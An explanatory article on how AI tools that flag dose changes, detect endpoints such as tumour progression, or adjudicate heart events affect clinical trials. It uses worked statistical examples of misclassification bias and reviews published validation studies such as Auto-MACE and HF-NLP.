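# AI that flags dose changes, detects endpoints or sorts patients in clinical trials

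## How a trial sets doses and counts outcomes, and where AI comes in

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people according to a protocol, which sets out how doctors treat and measure the participants and how statisticians analyse the results. An ethics committee has to approve the protocol before anyone enrols. Researchers judge the treatment by an outcome called the endpoint, such as death or the growth of a tumour past a set threshold. Between the first dose and the final count, people make many small judgements, such as how bad a side effect is or whether a shadow on a scan has really grown.

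Some trials now use AI for part of that work. Software may read a scan and report that the disease has progressed, warn that a dose should change, or sort participants by predicted risk or benefit. A flag is an AI output indicating that a participant may need a dose change or may have reached an endpoint. A wrong flag can harm the participant, who may lose a drug that was working. It can also distort the trial's result, which doctors will use to treat later patients.

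### One participant's path through a cancer trial

A woman with lung cancer that has spread to her liver might be offered a place in a trial of a new drug. Her oncologist is an investigator, who runs the trial at that hospital and is responsible for the participants there. The woman cannot start until she has given informed consent. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of the international standard for drug trials, requires that she be told about the risks, the alternatives, her chance of getting the new drug and the foreseeable reasons why her participation might end early. One of those reasons could be software flagging that her cancer has progressed.

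She is then randomly assigned to an arm, or treatment group. Randomisation stops anyone from steering the healthier patients towards the new drug. Many trials also use blinding, which means that participants, clinicians or assessors don't know who received which treatment. In a double-blind trial, neither she nor her oncologist knows. If she falls dangerously ill, the oncologist must be able to find out immediately which treatment she received, and must then explain why this was necessary to the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial.

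At each visit the oncologist looks for side effects and grades them on the scale in the US National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025): grade 1 is mild, grade 2 moderate, grade 3 severe, grade 4 life-threatening and grade 5 death. Some grades depend on a laboratory number. A count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, is grade 2 between 75,000 and 50,000 per cubic millimetre, grade 3 between 50,000 and 10,000, and grade 4 below that. Other grades require judgement. A side effect that keeps the patient from shopping or managing money is grade 2, and one that keeps her from washing or dressing is grade 3. US investigators have to report these grades as well as act on them, as the institute's *CTCAE and Adverse Event Reporting* explains.

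The protocol sets the dose according to the grade of the side effect. In the template that Case Western Reserve University (2018) provides for cancer protocols, grade 1 nausea or diarrhoea changes nothing. At grade 2, the patient stops the drug until the problem eases to grade 1, then resumes at the same dose. At grade 3, she stops and normally restarts one dose level lower. She comes off the trial's treatment if the side effect reaches grade 4, if a grade 3 pause lasts more than two weeks, or if she needs more than two reductions. If two side effects call for different doses, the investigator uses the lower one. Routine care is looser. For most grade 3 organ side effects, Cancer Care Ontario suggests a pause and then 75% of the previous dose, or whatever the drug regimen specifies. Case Western wants the protocol to state a specific amount instead of a percentage, which leaves less to each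 doctor's discretion.

Applying such a table takes no AI, because the grade determines the next dose. Errors can arise mostly in the grading, which depends partly on the scale used. A worked example in the Case Western template sets the threshold for the most severe platelet fall at 25,000, while the 2025 criteria set grade 4 below 10,000. Under the template's standard table, a participant with a count of 20,000 would leave treatment if grade 4 began at 25,000, but would only drop a dose level under the 2025 criteria. Software built on one version and used in a trial that follows the other would get this participant's dose wrong even if it read the count correctly.

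Scans follow their own timetable, usually one every six to eight weeks. Radiologists judge them by RECIST, the standard rules for deciding from measurements whether a tumour has responded or progressed. *Incorporating lesion-to-lesion heterogeneity into early oncology decision making* reports that virtually all solid-tumour trials use version 1.1, which Eisenhauer, Therasse and colleagues set out in *New response evaluation criteria in solid tumours* (2009). Before treatment, the radiologist picks up to five target lesions, at most two in any one organ, and adds up their diameters. A fall of at least 30% from that starting sum is a partial response. Progression is a rise of at least 20%, and at least 5 mm, over the smallest sum so far. A new lesion also counts as progression, as does unmistakable worsening in the lesions that the radiologist follows without measuring. The 5 mm condition helps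 keep measurement error from being counted as progression in participants whose tumours have almost gone. Growth from 12 mm to 15 mm, for example, is a 25% rise, but a slightly different measurement could easily produce it.

*RECIST 1.1 guidelines for solid tumors*, from the official RECIST site of the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC), gives the example of a patient whose sum is 165 mm at the start, 63 mm at week 8 and 65 mm at week 16. She is still in partial response, because 65 mm is barely above the low point of 63 mm. Progression would begin at 75.6 mm, when her tumours would still measure less than half of what they did at the start. If the true sum at the next scan were 72 mm, a reader who overstated each of four lesions by 1 mm would get 76 mm and call progression.

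The rules allow for uncertain findings. Dead tissue in a liver tumour, for example, can look like a new cyst. In such cases, Eisenhauer and colleagues allow treatment to continue until the next scheduled scan. If that scan confirms progression, the date of progression is the date it was first suspected. An AI flag on a doubtful lesion therefore doesn't have to force an immediate decision. A definite finding of progression usually does, because it ends the participant's treatment in many trials. It also sets the date used for progression-free survival, the time a participant lives without the disease getting worse, which is often the endpoint.

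### Who decides what

The oncologist in this story makes the medical decisions, but trials often give the authority to count a participant's outcome to people who don't treat her.

| Who | What they decide | Do they know who got which treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Trial design, contractors and computer systems; whether to follow the data monitoring committee's advice | Often not, in a double-blind trial |
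| Investigator | Medical care, toxicity grades and dose changes, within the protocol | Not in a double-blind trial |
| Ethics committee | Whether the trial may start and continue, and what participants must hear before consenting | It reviews the trial, not individual assignments |
| Clinical events committee | Whether a reported event, such as a possible heart attack, meets the protocol's criteria for an endpoint (adjudication) | Typically not, even when the doctors do |
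| Independent image readers | Whether the scans show response or progression | No |
| Data monitoring committee | Whether to advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial | Yes, it sees accumulating results by arm |

Not every trial has all of these. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, the sponsor may set up a data monitoring committee or an adjudication committee where the trial calls for one. An investigator or sponsor who delegates a task remains responsible for it.

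Andrews, Arul and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging AI-Enabled Tumor Assessment Tools on Radiological Images to Evaluate Treatment Effect*, point out that a reader at the treating site may call participants on the new drug responders to keep them on it, or call participants in the control arm non-responders so that they can switch treatments. Trials meant to support a drug's approval therefore generally send the scans to two independent radiologists, who read them separately without knowing the arm, and a third settles any disagreement.

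The same scan can thus have two readings, one from the hospital and one from the central readers. The central reading can also reach the investigator, who is responsible for reviewing centrally read scans that could affect treatment, unless the protocol withholds them, for example to protect blinding.

### Three jobs for AI

When AI detects an endpoint, an error normally affects the trial result before it affects a patient. Andrews and colleagues therefore argue that using a tool to measure a drug's effect is much less risky than using it to guide treatment, since researchers can analyse the scans after the trial is over and no patient is directly affected. That holds for scans from finished trials, but not when the clinic receives the AI's reading while the participant is still on treatment, because a false finding of progression can then lead doctors to stop a drug that works. The white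 paper, which comes from a working group with many members from drug companies and imaging-AI firms, does warn local radiologists against using AI results for clinical decisions. Experts at a January 2026 meeting put AI that directly affects endpoints in the same high-risk tier as AI that directly affects patient-facing decisions, according to the meeting's summary, Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development* (2026). Both positions are reasonable, since Andrews and colleagues focus on harm to the person in the trial, while the experts also count harm to the evidence.

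Errors in dose flags harm the participant first. If the AI misses a severe side effect, she may take another full dose. If it reports one that is not there, and nobody corrects it, she gets less of the drug than she should. Under the Case Western rules, two false grade 3 flags would use up both permitted reductions, and a third flag, even a correct one, would end her treatment. Unneeded reductions also harm the trial result later, because the arm as a whole has received less of the drug than the protocol intended.

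Sorting patients is harder to classify because the effect of an error depends on how the trial uses the AI's score. An AI might, for example, score how likely each patient is to stop treatment early, based on the first scan, a use that Andrews and colleagues mention. If the trial uses that score to choose someone's treatment, a wrong score affects that person first. If it uses the score only to balance the arms or to define subgroups for analysis, participants get the same care whatever the score, and an error affects the trial's result.

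Sensitivity and specificity measure how often an assessor, human or machine, is right. Sensitivity is the share of true events that it detects, and specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly does not flag. If 100 participants progress and an AI flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. If another 400 do not progress and it wrongly flags 20 of them, leaving 380 unflagged, its specificity is 95%. The effect of such errors on a trial's result depends on how common the event is and whether the errors are spread evenly across both arms.

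### Four ways of dividing the work

An AI with a given accuracy can be fairly safe or quite dangerous, depending on how the trial uses its output. In the simplest arrangement, the AI decides alone, and every error stands unless somebody notices it later.

An AI can serve as an independent reader, whose score enters the final result alongside a human's. Andrews and colleagues describe a version for tumour scans in which the AI replaces one of the two radiologists, and a third reader steps in only if the human and the AI disagree. An AI used as a supporting reader only determines whether another human must look, and its score never counts toward the result. Suppose a pathologist scores a biopsy 4 and the AI scores it 2. If the trial averages its readers' scores and the AI is an independent reader, the result is 3. If the AI is a supporting reader, the biopsy goes to a second pathologist because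 the scores differ, and if that pathologist also scores it 4, the result is 4. Neither arrangement catches a mistake that the human and the AI share, because no one else is asked to look when they agree.

Confidence-based triage reduces reviewers' workload by accepting the AI's decisions where the system is confident and sending the rest to people. The experts at the Duke Clinical Research Institute meeting judged that reviewing every AI output is not feasible at scale, and named triage by uncertainty among the alternatives. Trial designers can raise the confidence threshold so that people review more cases, but mistakes above the threshold still go unreviewed. The scheme's reliability therefore depends on how closely the system's confidence matches its accuracy.

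Human reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The order of work probably matters, because a radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer has at least formed a view to defend. Andrews and colleagues propose that order for local readers, but it may not be the usual one. In *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026) had two people and six language models classify 15 registered trials involving AI. The consensus was that in 13 of them the AI gave its output first and a human then decided. They picked the 15 for variety, so the figure doesn't show how common this order is in trials generally. They also found the order of work and the degree of human oversight hard to determine from registry records.

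### AI as a tool and AI as the treatment

Many trials that involve AI test the AI itself, by comparing how patients do with and without the software in their care. The software may even be all or part of the therapy, and Woolley and colleagues have a category for AI as a therapeutic component. In a drug trial, the AI is a tool for measuring or dosing, and the trial tests the drug. Some trials fall between these two types, such as those that test a dosing program by letting it set the dose of an established medicine.

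A trial of the AI itself measures the effects of the AI's mistakes, so if the software harms people, its group should do worse. But in a drug trial, both arms usually get the same software, so comparing them can't show how the participants would have fared without it. If the AI misses a tenth of all progressions in both arms, the comparison won't show this, and the investigators will find out only if people read some of the same scans independently.

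## What the statistics say a wrong flag does

Imagine a cancer trial with 400 participants on a new drug and 400 on a placebo. Within a year the disease really progresses in 30% of the treated arm and 40% of the control arm, which is 120 people and 160 people. Nobody running the trial knows these figures. They know only what an AI reports from the scans, and over the year it has a sensitivity (Se) of 0.90 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.95. If p is the true share of participants who progress, the share that the AI reports is:

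Observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The number before the plus sign is how many real progressions the AI detects, and the number after it is how many stable participants it wrongly reports as progressing. In the treated arm, the AI detects 108 of the 120 progressions and adds 14 false ones from the 280 stable participants, so it reports progression in 122 participants, or 30.5%. In the control arm, it detects 144 of 160 and adds 12 false ones from 240, for a total of 156, or 39%.

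### Equal errors in both arms

Each reported rate is within about a point of the truth, but the difference between the arms has fallen from 10 points to 8.5. Misses lower the count of progressions more in the arm where more people progress (16 against 12), and false calls raise it more in the arm where fewer do (14 against 12). When both arms have the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, here 0.85. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, write the same factor as one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. With both rates at 15%, a real difference of 20 points would appear as 14.

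Errors that are equally common in both arms make an effective drug look weaker, but they don't bias the result for a drug with no effect, because 0.85 times a true difference of zero is still zero. Understating a drug's effect is usually safer than overstating it, except in a trial meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, where a smaller difference favours the new drug.

A trial needs more participants to make up for the errors. The number needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference, and 1/0.85² is 1.38, so the invented trial would need about 554 people per arm instead of 400. With 400 per arm, its chance of a statistically significant result would drop from about 85% to about 72%.

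Less accurate assessors make a trial much more likely to miss a real effect. Kahan and colleagues simulated trials of 1,000 patients that would detect a real effect 80% of the time with perfect assessment. With one assessor who was wrong 20% of the time in both directions, the trials detected it about 40% of the time. A majority vote of three such assessors raised that to 56% when their mistakes were mostly unrelated, but only from 39.6% to 39.7% when they nearly always agreed. Pairing an AI with a human reader should likewise help only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

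False calls matter more when the endpoint is rare. If the true rates were 3% and 4%, the measured difference would still be 0.85 times the true difference, but about three in five of the reported events would be false. The trial would need about three times as many participants as it would with perfect detection.

It also matters whether a quoted specificity is per scan or per participant. Someone scanned every eight weeks has six scans in a year, and one false call is enough to count as progression. If the AI were right about 95% of stable scans and its errors were independent, it would wrongly report progression in 26% of stable participants by the end of the year. Keeping that figure to 5% would require a specificity of about 99.1% per scan. Real errors probably cluster in the same difficult patients, which would reduce the number of participants wrongly reported as progressing.

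### Errors that differ between arms

Differential misclassification can understate or overstate a drug's benefit. Suppose the drug causes swelling that the AI mistakes for growth, so that specificity falls to 0.90 in the treated arm only. False calls in that arm double from 14 to 28, the reported rate rises to 34%, and the trial shows only half of the drug's real benefit. If specificity instead falls only in the control arm, the drug looks better than it is. This could happen if doctors who suspect that a patient is on placebo order extra scans, which give the AI more chances to be wrong.

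| The invented trial | Treated arm | Control arm | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| AI with equal errors | 30.5% | 39% | 8.5 points |
| Extra false calls in the treated arm | 34% | 39% | 5 points |
| Extra false calls in the control arm | 30.5% | 42% | 11.5 points |
| Useless drug (40% progress in both arms), extra false calls in the control arm | 39% | 42% | 3 points |

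In the last row, the apparent benefit comes entirely from error. With 400 participants per arm, the chance of a statistically significant difference is about 14%, when it should be 5%. With 2,000 per arm, it is nearly 50%, because a larger trial estimates the same false difference more precisely.

Immunotherapy can cause such swelling by drawing immune cells into a tumour, which makes it look bigger before it shrinks. *Rethinking Immunotherapy Resistance in Melanoma* gives a pooled rate of 6.0% across solid tumours, about the size of the extra error in the table. The review also cites a melanoma cohort in which 33.6% of the patients first classed as progressing did not meet the criteria for confirmed progression at follow-up. That percentage is higher partly because it covers only patients already classed as progressing.

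Blinding doesn't prevent this kind of error, because a treatment can itself make a disease easier or harder to detect, as Heng and Shaw (2022) point out in *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments Subject to Outcome Misclassification*. Their example is a large trial that tested whether finasteride, a drug that shrinks the prostate, prevents prostate cancer. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 18% of the men on the drug and 24% of those on placebo, but high-grade cancer was more common on the drug (6.4% against 5.1%). Finasteride may have promoted dangerous tumours or made them easier for a biopsy to find. *A tale of two trials*, a review of this trial and a similar one, describes a continuing debate and adds that the final analysis left out more than 40% of each group.

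Among human readers, differential error seems to be small on average. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared hospital and central readings of progression in 92 reports of open-label trials, where the doctors knew the treatment. Hospital readings made the drugs look about 5% better by the hazard ratio, which is the rate of progression in the treated arm divided by the rate in the control arm. *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials* (Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues, 2023) found a gap of about 6% in open-label trials and 1% in double-blind ones. Outside cancer, a Cochrane review of 47 trials, cited in *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process*, found no average difference between the results from hospitals and from adjudicators.

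These averages are only partly reassuring about AI. Software that receives only the scan should avoid one source of human bias, which is knowing the patient's treatment. But a single model may read every scan in the trial. If it mistakes swelling caused by the drug for growth, it will do so at every hospital, whereas some human readers might get it right.

Sjoquist, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes*, simulated how errors in progression dates would affect the results of a small cancer trial. They moved the progression date four weeks later for 20% of the participants on the drug and four weeks earlier for 20% of those on placebo. This changed a true hazard ratio of 0.75 to 0.60, making the drug's effect look much stronger. When they moved the dates of 20% of participants in random directions, the estimated chance of detecting the effect fell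 only from 38% to 32%.

Heng and Shaw measure how fragile a result is by its "warning accuracy", the accuracy at or below which the true outcomes might lead to a different conclusion. In the invented trial with equal errors, the AI reports 122 progressions against 156, a statistically significant difference. Correcting just eight missed progressions in the treated arm would be enough to make the difference non-significant by the ordinary test for two proportions. Eight people are 1% of the trial, and the AI misreads 54. This is a worst case, because errors rarely all fall where they do the most damage, but it shows that high overall accuracy isn't enough to establish that a result is sound.

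Dropping an ambiguous kind of event can be better than counting it unevenly between trial arms. For STRIDE, a trial on preventing injuries from falls, *Estimation of ascertainment bias and its effect on power in clinical trials* (2020) estimates that inflating one class of events by 9% in the intervention arm would reduce power as much as losing 43% of all observed events.

Statisticians who know the error rates can run the formula backwards:

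True rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the control arm, this correction turns the observed 39% back into the true 40%. But if nobody has noticed that specificity is only 0.90 in the treated arm, the correction turns the observed 34% there into 34.1%, when the true rate is 30%. The error rates therefore have to come from checks in both arms.

### False dose flags

Suppose the same trial's software also reads blood results and symptom reports at every visit and flags when the dose should be reduced, again with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Participants need a reduction at 2% of visits, or 20 in every 1,000. The software flags 18 of those 20 and misses 2. It also flags 49 of the 980 visits at which the dose should stay the same, so only 27% of its 67 flags are correct. Raising specificity to 0.99 would cut the false flags to about 10 and make nearly two-thirds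 of the flags correct.

If each participant made ten visits and doctors followed every flag, about four in ten participants would have at least one needless dose reduction, assuming errors at different visits are independent. A participant whose dose was cut to 75% after the first of six cycles and stayed there would receive 79% of the planned drug. *Romiplostim in chemotherapy‐induced thrombocytopenia* cites a retrospective study of 3,866 people with advanced lung cancer, in which those who received less than 85% of the planned dose intensity, or had delays of a week or more, tended to die sooner. Sicker patients have more cuts and delays, so the study can't show how much of the difference the lower dose caused.

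A missed reduction can do more harm, because another full dose may make a severe side effect life-threatening, which under the Case Western rules would also end the participant's treatment. At the rates above, there are about 25 needless flags for every miss. That is a good trade only if one miss is worse than 25 unneeded reductions, which is a medical judgement because accuracy figures don't measure harm.

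### Dosing software as part of the treatment

A lower dose of placebo is still placebo, so needless reductions affect only the drug arm, where they are likely to reduce both the benefit and the side effects. Failing to flag a needed reduction in that arm makes the drug look more toxic. The trial therefore tests the drug as dosed with this software. A hospital that later uses the drug without the software, or with a different version, gives a somewhat different treatment from the one in the trial.

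A faulty measuring device caused this problem in ROCKET AF, a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban (Xarelto) against warfarin in 14,264 people with an irregular heartbeat. Doctors adjust warfarin by the INR, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, and the trial aimed to keep it between 2 and 3. The device could read too low, so doctors might have given too much warfarin and caused bleeding. That would have made rivaroxaban look safer by comparison.

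J. Robert Powell of the University of North Carolina pointed out in a letter that, of 767 samples with a laboratory INR above 4, the device had read 219 as below 3. Patel, Hellkamp and Fox (2016) replied for the trial's leaders in *Point-of-Care Warfarin Monitoring in the ROCKET AF Trial*. They wrote that warfarin patients with discrepant readings had bled more but had also had more strokes, while overdosing should have raised only the bleeding. Excluding all patients with discrepant readings gave results similar to the original ones. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that the fault had only a marginal effect on the results, and its US counterpart, the FDA (2016), judged the effects on strokes and bleeding minimal.

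The regulators are probably right, but they had limited data. Laboratory samples existed for only 6% of the device's readings, and Patel and colleagues acknowledged that a full answer would need paired values from the whole trial. The comparison was possible only because the trial had stored those samples at weeks 12 and 24.

### Flags that reveal the treatment

ROCKET AF also had to disguise dose changes. Unlike rivaroxaban, warfarin needs regular adjustment, so these changes would have revealed who was taking it. *Newer Anticoagulants for Non-Valvular Atrial Fibrillation* describes how patients on rivaroxaban received sham INR values and sham adjustments to their placebo tablets.

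AI dose flags can reveal which arm a participant is in in the same way, and careful review makes them more revealing. Suppose placebo participants in the invented trial really need a dose reduction at 0.2% of visits, a tenth of the rate on the drug. Most flags are false, so the AI flags the two arms at similar rates, about 52 per 1,000 visits on placebo and 67 on the drug. An oncologist who guesses "drug" after seeing an unreviewed flag would be right only 56% of the time. After reviewers remove the false flags, about 2 remain per 1,000 visits on placebo and 18 on the drug, and the same guess is right 91% of the time.

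Even without AI, investigators can get clues about which treatment a patient is receiving. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* notes that side effects can suggest the treatment even in double-blind trials. An AI flag adds to these clues when it draws on something the oncologist would not otherwise see, such as a laboratory value that the trial withholds.

An oncologist who has guessed a patient's arm may then judge scans differently. Sjoquist and colleagues worried about this in INTEGRATE, a trial of regorafenib for stomach and oesophageal cancer, because the drug can cause a rash that suggests who is taking it. Doctors also had a reason to call progression early, because participants whose cancer progressed could learn their treatment and, if they had been on placebo, switch to the drug. Central reviewers found evidence of progression before unblinding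 in 82 of 86 cases. The hazard ratio was 0.39 using the hospitals' progression dates and 0.40 after central review, but the reviewers worked mostly from written scan reports and might have missed bias in the original readings.

### Data lost after a false progression call

In the version of the invented trial where the drug causes swelling, the AI wrongly reports progression in 28 treated participants. If their oncologists act on the reports, all 28 lose a drug that was controlling their cancer. Some may then really progress because they stopped taking it.

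The trial often loses their later scans as well. According to *Time-to-event estimands and loss to follow-up in oncology* (2022), when central readers review the scans afterwards and disagree that the cancer had grown, they have no further images, so the statisticians have to censor the participant. They count her as free of progression up to her last scan and leave her out after that, assuming she would have fared like the participants who stayed. *The Role of Occlusion* (2022) makes the general point that a patient whom nobody will assess is no longer at risk of having an event detected.

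The assumption fails if people with doubtful scans are more likely than others to progress soon, a problem called informative censoring. Suppose the AI reports progression in 40 control participants at the first scan, before anyone has really progressed, and central readers later disagree. Thirty of the 40 would have progressed within the year. The remaining 360 include 130 who progress, so the estimated progression rate is 36% instead of 40%, and the drug looks less useful than it is. If the same thing happened only in the treated arm, the estimate there would fall from 30% to 25%, and the drug would look more useful than it is.

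Central review, the usual protection against biased hospital readings, can therefore introduce its own bias. Reading scans centrally in real time, before the oncologist acts, reduces the loss. But *Time-to-event estimands and loss to follow-up in oncology* warns that the central result may then influence or replace the hospital's own reading.

### Reviewing only the positive flags

Because AI flags only a few of the many scans, trial staff may want to check only those. Human adjudication often works like this. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* found that some trials send adjudicators only the events that hospitals report, while others add a subset of further events or send every participant's record.

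Counting an event only if both assessors call it makes false calls rarer and misses more common. Suppose a radiologist with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 checks every participant whom the AI reports as progressing, and the two make unrelated mistakes. Their combined specificity is 0.9975, but their combined sensitivity is the AI's 0.90 times the radiologist's 0.95, or 0.855. The true difference is then multiplied by 0.8525, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone and 0.90 if the radiologist had read everything. Kahan and colleagues conclude that trials should avoid this arrangement unless the threshold for sending a case to review is extremely low. They also find it contradictory to trust the initial assessor to rule events out but not to rule them in.

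That advice assumes the effect is measured in percentage points. It looks too strict for trials that report a ratio, as cancer trials usually do. After the radiologist's check, the reported rates are 25.8% and 34.4%. Their ratio is 0.75, the same as the true ratio of 30 to 40. With the AI alone, the ratio is 0.78. The misses cancel out of the ratio when almost all the false calls are gone and the AI misses the same share of events in each arm.

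The AI's misses don't cancel out between the arms if the drug makes real growth harder for the AI to detect. With a sensitivity of 0.80 in the treated arm and 0.90 in the control arm, the treated-to-control ratio after review is 0.67, which makes the drug look better than it is. Nobody would find out, because the reviewers never open the scans in which the AI missed growth.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on AI-labelled data, notes that false positives are easy to measure because the flagged group is small. Yet in its example, removing the misses removed all the bias, while removing the false positives removed none. Its labels recorded treatments rather than outcomes, so the example is only a parallel, but misses are hard to find in trials too. In the invented trial with equal errors, the AI misses 28 progressions among 522 unflagged participants, so a random sample of 100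 would turn up about five. Missed dose reductions are much harder to find, because a reviewer would have to read about 470 unflagged visits for each one.

### Changing the model during the trial

Suppose that halfway through the trial the software company releases a version that draws tumour borders slightly wider, adding 1 mm to each diameter. Its readings may be as good as the old ones on their own, but RECIST compares each scan with the smallest earlier sum of diameters, which the old version measured. With four target lesions, every sum rises by 4 mm even if no tumour has grown. That is 6% growth for a participant whose smallest sum was 63 mm, almost a third of the way to the 20% threshold for progression, but 2% for one whose sum never fell below 165 mm. The participants whose tumours shrank most are now closest to a false call of progression. If the drug works, most of them are taking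 it, so the update causes differential misclassification even though it was identical in both arms.

Earlier accuracy checks also no longer apply. If the new version has a specificity of 0.90 in both arms, it will report progression in 42% of control participants. A correction that still assumes 0.95 gives 43.5%, but the true rate is 40%. If the trial changes the share of new participants assigned to each arm at about the same time, the arms will contain different proportions of readings from the old and new versions.

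Many standard corrections for misclassification assume that participants are independent, which may not hold if the model is retrained on the trial's own early cases. Heng and Shaw observe a similar problem in laboratories, which routinely calibrate instruments on earlier results, so whether one participant's outcome is recorded correctly can depend on other participants' outcomes.

Human reviewers' standards can also shift during a trial, and it is hard to settle afterwards whether they did. Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, argue that central adjudication inflated the benefit of the heart drug ticagrelor, and that the balance of disagreements with hospitals changed between 2007–2008 and 2009. Several of them are long-standing critics of the trial, and the analysis has visible errors, with two confidence intervals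 that don't contain their own estimates.

With software, researchers can at least run the new version on the old scans and count the differences. Locking the model, so that its version, settings and thresholds stay fixed throughout the trial, avoids these differences. If an update is unavoidable, re-reading every earlier scan with the new version makes the measurements comparable again, but it can't restore treatment that participants lost because of the old version's mistakes.

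## AI re-judging heart attacks, strokes and deaths in finished trials

A finished heart trial usually keeps the hospital records that its clinical events committee read, along with the committee's decisions. Researchers can give the same records to an AI, count how often it agrees with the committee, and recalculate the trial's result from the AI's answers. The test can't harm the participants, because their treatment in the trial is over.

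The main appeal of using AI to re-judge events is saving time and money. For each suspected event, the committee's physicians have to read a dossier from the hospital. Badrouchi (2025), in *Applications of AI in Event Adjudication*, describes this as one of the slowest and most expensive tasks in a trial, and adds that reviewers' judgments vary and that they often don't record their reasons. Leonardi (2021), in *Comparison of Investigator Reported and Clinical Event Committee–Adjudicated Outcome Events in GLASSY*, notes that death from any cause typically needs no adjudication, but the cause of a death or the type of a heart attack may.

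### Heart failure admissions

The first tests across many hospitals concerned heart failure. In *Natural Language Processing for Adjudication of Heart Failure*, Cunningham, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested a language-processing model from a single health system on INVESTED, a trial of two flu vaccines in 5,260 people with cardiovascular disease. The model and the trial's committee agreed on whether heart failure had caused the hospital stay in 87% of 4,060 cases. Measured against the committee's judgments, the model had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 84%.

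That specificity is a problem when most admissions have another cause. The committee attributed 1,074 of the admissions to heart failure. At its error rates, the model would have classified nearly 1,500 as heart failure, about a third of them wrongly.

Training the model further on half of the trial's own hospital stays raised its agreement with the committee on the rest to 93%. The committee's reviewers agreed with each other 94% of the time, so the model did about as well as another reviewer. But a new trial using this method would need its committee to judge a large batch of events before the AI could start.

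*Natural Language Processing to Adjudicate Heart Failure Hospitalizations in Global Clinical Trials*, by Marti-Castellote, Reeder and colleagues, describes HF-NLP, a model built from three international trials and tested on a fourth, DELIVER. DELIVER compared the drug dapagliflozin with placebo in about 6,000 people with heart failure. HF-NLP agreed with the trial's committee on 83% of events. It marked 16% as uncertain, and human review of those would have raised agreement to 91%. The hazard ratio was 0.76 with HF-NLP's classifications and 0.77 with the committee's.

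Out of every 100 events, HF-NLP and the committee disagreed on 17, and reviewing the 16 events where the model was uncertain would have removed 8 of those disagreements. The model therefore disagreed with the committee on about half of the events where it was uncertain and about one in nine where it was confident. The summary of Badrouchi's talk reports higher agreement, 96%, where the model was confident. If that were right, agreement after review would have been about 97%, not the published 91%, which is the safer figure to use.

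### Auto-MACE

Many heart trials use a combined endpoint called MACE (major adverse cardiovascular events), which counts cardiovascular deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and non-fatal strokes. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-MACE, a system the researchers built from two models to judge all three. OpenAI's o1-mini makes the decision, following written instructions that the researchers refined over several rounds. Clinical Longformer, a language model for long medical texts that was trained on events committees had already judged, then assigns a confidence level.

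They tested the system on PARADISE-MI, a trial comparing sacubitril/valsartan with ramipril in 5,661 people whose heart attack had left them with a weakened heart or congested lungs. The table's last row and column are calculated from the published figures.

| | Deaths | Possible heart attacks | Possible strokes | All events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events to judge | 455 | 659 | 167 | 1,281 |
| AI confident | 315 (69%) | 301 (46%) | 136 (81%) | 752 (59%) |
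| Agreement with the committee, all events | 86% | 76% | 84% | 81% |
| Agreement where confident | 97% | 89% | 88% | 92% |
| Agreement where not confident | 61% | 65% | about 66% | 64% |

People would still need to review 529 events (41%), because on those events the system agrees with the committee not much more often than guessing would on a yes-or-no question. If reviewers repeated the committee's decisions on all 529, disagreements would fall from about 250 to about 60, and overall agreement would reach about 95%.

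Auto-MACE's confidence rating is most useful for deaths, where its classifications matched the committee's in 97% of confident cases and 61% of the rest. The rating is least useful for strokes, because four in five were classified confidently and 12% of those classifications differed from the committee's.

Heart attacks are the hardest to judge. The diagnosis relies heavily on troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Badrouchi reports that the AI had trouble extracting troponin types and values from the dossiers. She also warns about bias from handwritten, scanned or translated records, which are common in multinational trials.

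Despite the disagreements, the trial's result barely changed. The hazard ratio was 0.91 with Auto-MACE (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.07) and 0.90 with the committee (0.77 to 1.05).

### Telephone calls and unsorted notes

A committee's dossier is a prepared file. Results have been more mixed where researchers gave AI rougher material.

*A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used recorded calls from a Chinese trial of software that estimates blood flow from heart scans. After a year, staff had phoned participants or their relatives to ask about hospital stays, surgery and medication. The researchers converted 1,046 calls to text and trained a small open model, Qwen2-7B, to answer five questions about each one. The trained version, Fu-LLM, agreed 93.7% of the time with experienced staff who had listened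 to the same calls. Agreement was 72.5% for Qwen2-7B without this training, and between 82.5% and 86.1% for five general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Fu-LLM also scored higher than four trainee radiologists on calls from one hospital (92.3% versus 83.4%), though each trainee had done only about 30 such interviews. Its mistakes included counting operations from before the trial as new and reporting a death because the speech-recognition software had misheard a word that sounds like the Chinese word for "dead".

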